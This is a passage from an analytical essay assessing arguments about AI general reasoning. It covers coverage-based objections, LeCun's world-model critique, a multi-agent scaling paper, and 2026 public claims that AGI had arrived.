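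1. Models reason well only in domains that meet both conditions.
2. People can reason about subjects they know little about.
3. Models therefore lack the general reasoning ability that people have, and they move into new domains only as people supply the data and the checks.

The second premise needs some qualification, since a doctor reasons better about diseases than about contracts. The argument depends on whether models lose much more ability than people do on unfamiliar problems.

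Astra's later scores on ARC-AGI-3 appear to refute the first premise. The games require almost no prior knowledge, and ARC Prize checked that they differed from one another. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Remembering the solution to one game would therefore help little with another.

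But the games also meet both of ARC Prize's conditions. Software can tell whether a player has won, and once the format was public, developers could create any number of practice games. The same paper describes how this could have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. A model writes new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. This can scale to millions of puzzles. Without knowing whether OpenAI did something similar for Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's scores contradict the coverage argument or are another example of it.

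This defence goes too far if its supporters take every success as proof that the training covered the task, because then no result could count against the argument. They need to say in advance what counts as coverage. If it means training on a game's particular rules, Astra's scores are strong evidence against the first premise, because Astra had to discover those rules by playing. If it means practice on the same general kind of problem, the scores are consistent with the premise.

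Recent mathematics raises the same issue. *AI #196*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Claude and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem, in November 2026. Anthropic later used Claude to reduce the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so this is the sort of domain in which ARC Prize expected models to succeed. But the proof does show that a model can go well beyond the solutions in its training data.

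The same newsletter issue calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Models are trained on far more prose than proofs, so lack of data can't be the reason. The reason could be that writing has no exact check, though judgements of writing are partly a matter of taste. The agents that worked on unpublished research questions similarly did the engineering but failed to answer the questions.

To settle this, researchers would need to vary the two conditions separately. They could invent a domain after a model's training, let some test-takers check their answers as they worked while giving others no feedback, and compare how much the performance of models and people dropped in each case. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had trained the models on anything similar. If the models' performance dropped no more than people's, the coverage argument would fail.

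### LeCun's argument from world models

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that they lack a world model, which would let them predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions. A system with a world model can compare possible actions before trying any. LeCun wants machines to learn such models largely by watching and acting, as infants do, and to predict the important features of what happens next instead of every word or pixel.

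He argues that training on ever more text will not produce human-level intelligence, because such intelligence includes the ability to predict and plan in the physical world, and text contains only a small part of what people learn about that world by seeing and acting.

In November 2026, LeCun responded to a claim that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports him as saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. He added that robots still can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training.

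The point about learning speed is stronger than the one about driving in all conditions. A teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely in every situation either, and few people can. The teenager's 17 years of earlier experience support LeCun's argument, because he thinks those years supply the world model that makes the driving lessons so effective. Language models have had a vast amount of earlier training too, but it doesn't seem to help them nearly as much with driving.

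The San Diego group replies that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. A language model meets that definition if it can say that a glass will break when someone drops it on a stone floor. LeCun's definition is more demanding, because a robot needs to predict the fall closely enough to catch the glass.

Many of the earlier results support LeCun. Models that had mastered university subjects struggled to follow a tangled line, and video models let toy cars drive through walls. Gemini Robotics 2 could usually unscrew a light bulb but not screw one in.

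The best evidence against him is that language-based training helps with physical tasks. Web data made Physical Intelligence's robots better at handling unfamiliar types of objects, though recordings of other robots helped even more. Astra also wrote programs that predicted what would happen in an ARC-AGI-3 maze, and checked the predictions against the game. These programs are a kind of world model, though the maze is small and predictable.

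These results support LeCun's premise that text is not enough, but not his stronger conclusion that language models are the wrong starting point. A successful robot might combine a language model with a great deal of video and physical practice. Researchers could test LeCun's conclusion by comparing a robot based on a language model with one based on the kind of predictive model he favours. Both robots would need the same body and amount of practice, and outsiders would choose the test tasks. If the robot based on a language model learned unfamiliar jobs just as quickly, researchers would have little reason to abandon language models as a starting point.

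### The argument for networks of agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a network of specialised agents is a better route to AGI than a single, ever larger model. They try to derive this mathematically in the paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Liao and colleagues assume that the world contains K kinds of task, each with its own best set of weights. A single model has to use the same weights for all of them, so training produces compromise weights. If the best weights for poker differ from the best weights for contract law, the model will do worse at each than a specialist would. They call this the "average trap". The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the compromise weights and each task's best weights.

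They then compare how much data the two approaches need. Let D be the number of dimensions of the whole problem, roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary. Let d be the largest number that any one specialist has to deal with. With N training examples, and ignoring constant factors, their estimates are:

error of the single model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of the specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

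Suppose there are 10 specialists, D is 20 and d is 5. With a million examples, the single model is better, with an error of about 0.50 compared with 0.63 for the specialists. With a billion examples, the specialists are much better, with an error of about 0.16 compared with 0.35 for the single model. Both errors fall as powers of N, so Liao and colleagues are wrong to describe the specialists' error as falling "exponentially faster" as the data grows. The amount of data the single model needs does grow exponentially as D increases.

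The network also needs a router to send each task to the right specialist. The expected loss from routing is the chance of choosing the wrong specialist multiplied by the harm this does, and both tend to rise as specialists are added. Liao and colleagues claim that adding agents at first brings more benefit from specialisation, so there is a best number of agents. But the term in their formula that should capture this benefit gets worse as the number of agents rises. Their claim would hold only if dividing the tasks more finely also made each one simpler.

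They also extend the argument to agents that pass work to one another. An early mistake can grow as it moves through the network, so they recommend adding critics or votes where errors would otherwise build up.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In the data comparison, the single model has to learn about the whole D-dimensional space, while the specialists start with the tasks already sorted. But Liao and colleagues also assume that real data occupies only small regions of that space. A large neural network might find those regions without help, which would remove much of the specialists' advantage.

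A large model is also less certain to fall into the average trap, because it may have room for many skills without much conflict between them. In the earlier cases, training one model on dissimilar card games caused interference, but π0.7 matched several robot specialists with a single set of weights.

The derivation assumes a fixed list of task types and nearly perfect routing, which is a more basic problem for cognitive flexibility. A new kind of task would have no specialist, and the router would never have learned where to send it. Even if the mathematics is right, it shows only how a network could efficiently cover a range of tasks known in advance.

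Liao and colleagues acknowledge that networks of agents often fail in practice, which they blame on poorly designed connections between the agents. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) reports that several agents can beat one on tasks that involve exploring many options, but also introduce coordination failures. Blaming design makes the theory hard to test, because any failure could be blamed on the design. A fairer test would set the network's design before anyone chose the tasks and give a single model the same computing budget. The four agents that beat *Minecraft* don't settle the matter, because they all used the same model and their one run doesn't show how a single agent would have done.

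This argument also raises the question of whether competence supplied by a harness belongs to the AI system. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* says it does, because practical ability comes from the model and the harness working together. This is clearly right for someone who only wants the work done, but to judge flexibility we need to know whether the model or the harness solved the problem.

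Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3, which allows general tools but not ones made for the test, works here too. Programs that a system writes for itself during a task should also count as its own. By this standard, many networks of agents deserve only partial credit. Liao and colleagues themselves complain that most current ones are fixed pipelines based on people's ideas of how to divide the work.

*The Wealth of Agents* (2026) proposes combining agents from many developers, so that each contributes abilities the others lack. This could greatly extend what a system can do. But if the system can handle a new kind of task only after a developer adds an agent for it, its wider range comes from the developer's work.

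### Claims that AGI has arrived

Public claims that AGI has arrived have rarely included a testable definition. One exception came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said AGI had already been achieved. This is a strange economic test, because a system could pass it by creating a single popular product and still be unable to do most jobs.

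The claims became more prominent when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He named no test. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term.

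Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's own Charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that that definition requires broad ability across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without constant direction. It also notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI. The published results on paid work don't show that Astra outperforms people at most of it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more charitably, as predicting how people would later see this period. No present test could confirm or refute such a prediction.

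Three days later, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (September 2026). Huang plainly did have one, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

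Marcus also accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and said Astra met only one or two of the points. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus did not use the definition he had helped develop with Hendrycks and colleagues. The ten points came from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence rather than AGI.

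Forrester has a point, because an AGI test that most people would fail conflicts with the San Diego group's reasonable second premise. Marcus was still right that Huang needed a definition, and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues would have been a better basis for the argument. Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test, so AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) more usefully compared Astra with several that researchers had already proposed.

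By November, some of the claims were about superintelligence. In a discussion of the Riemann hypothesis on 22 November, Elon Musk said it had undeniably arrived. LeCun was replying to this claim when he gave his examples of driving and robots. El Cronista notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant. The proof is evidence of extraordinary mathematical ability but, like superhuman chess, it doesn't show that the same system can handle other kinds of problem.

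In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an Amazon conference that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he expected them to help discover new science. The report does not say he claimed that OpenAI had reached AGI.
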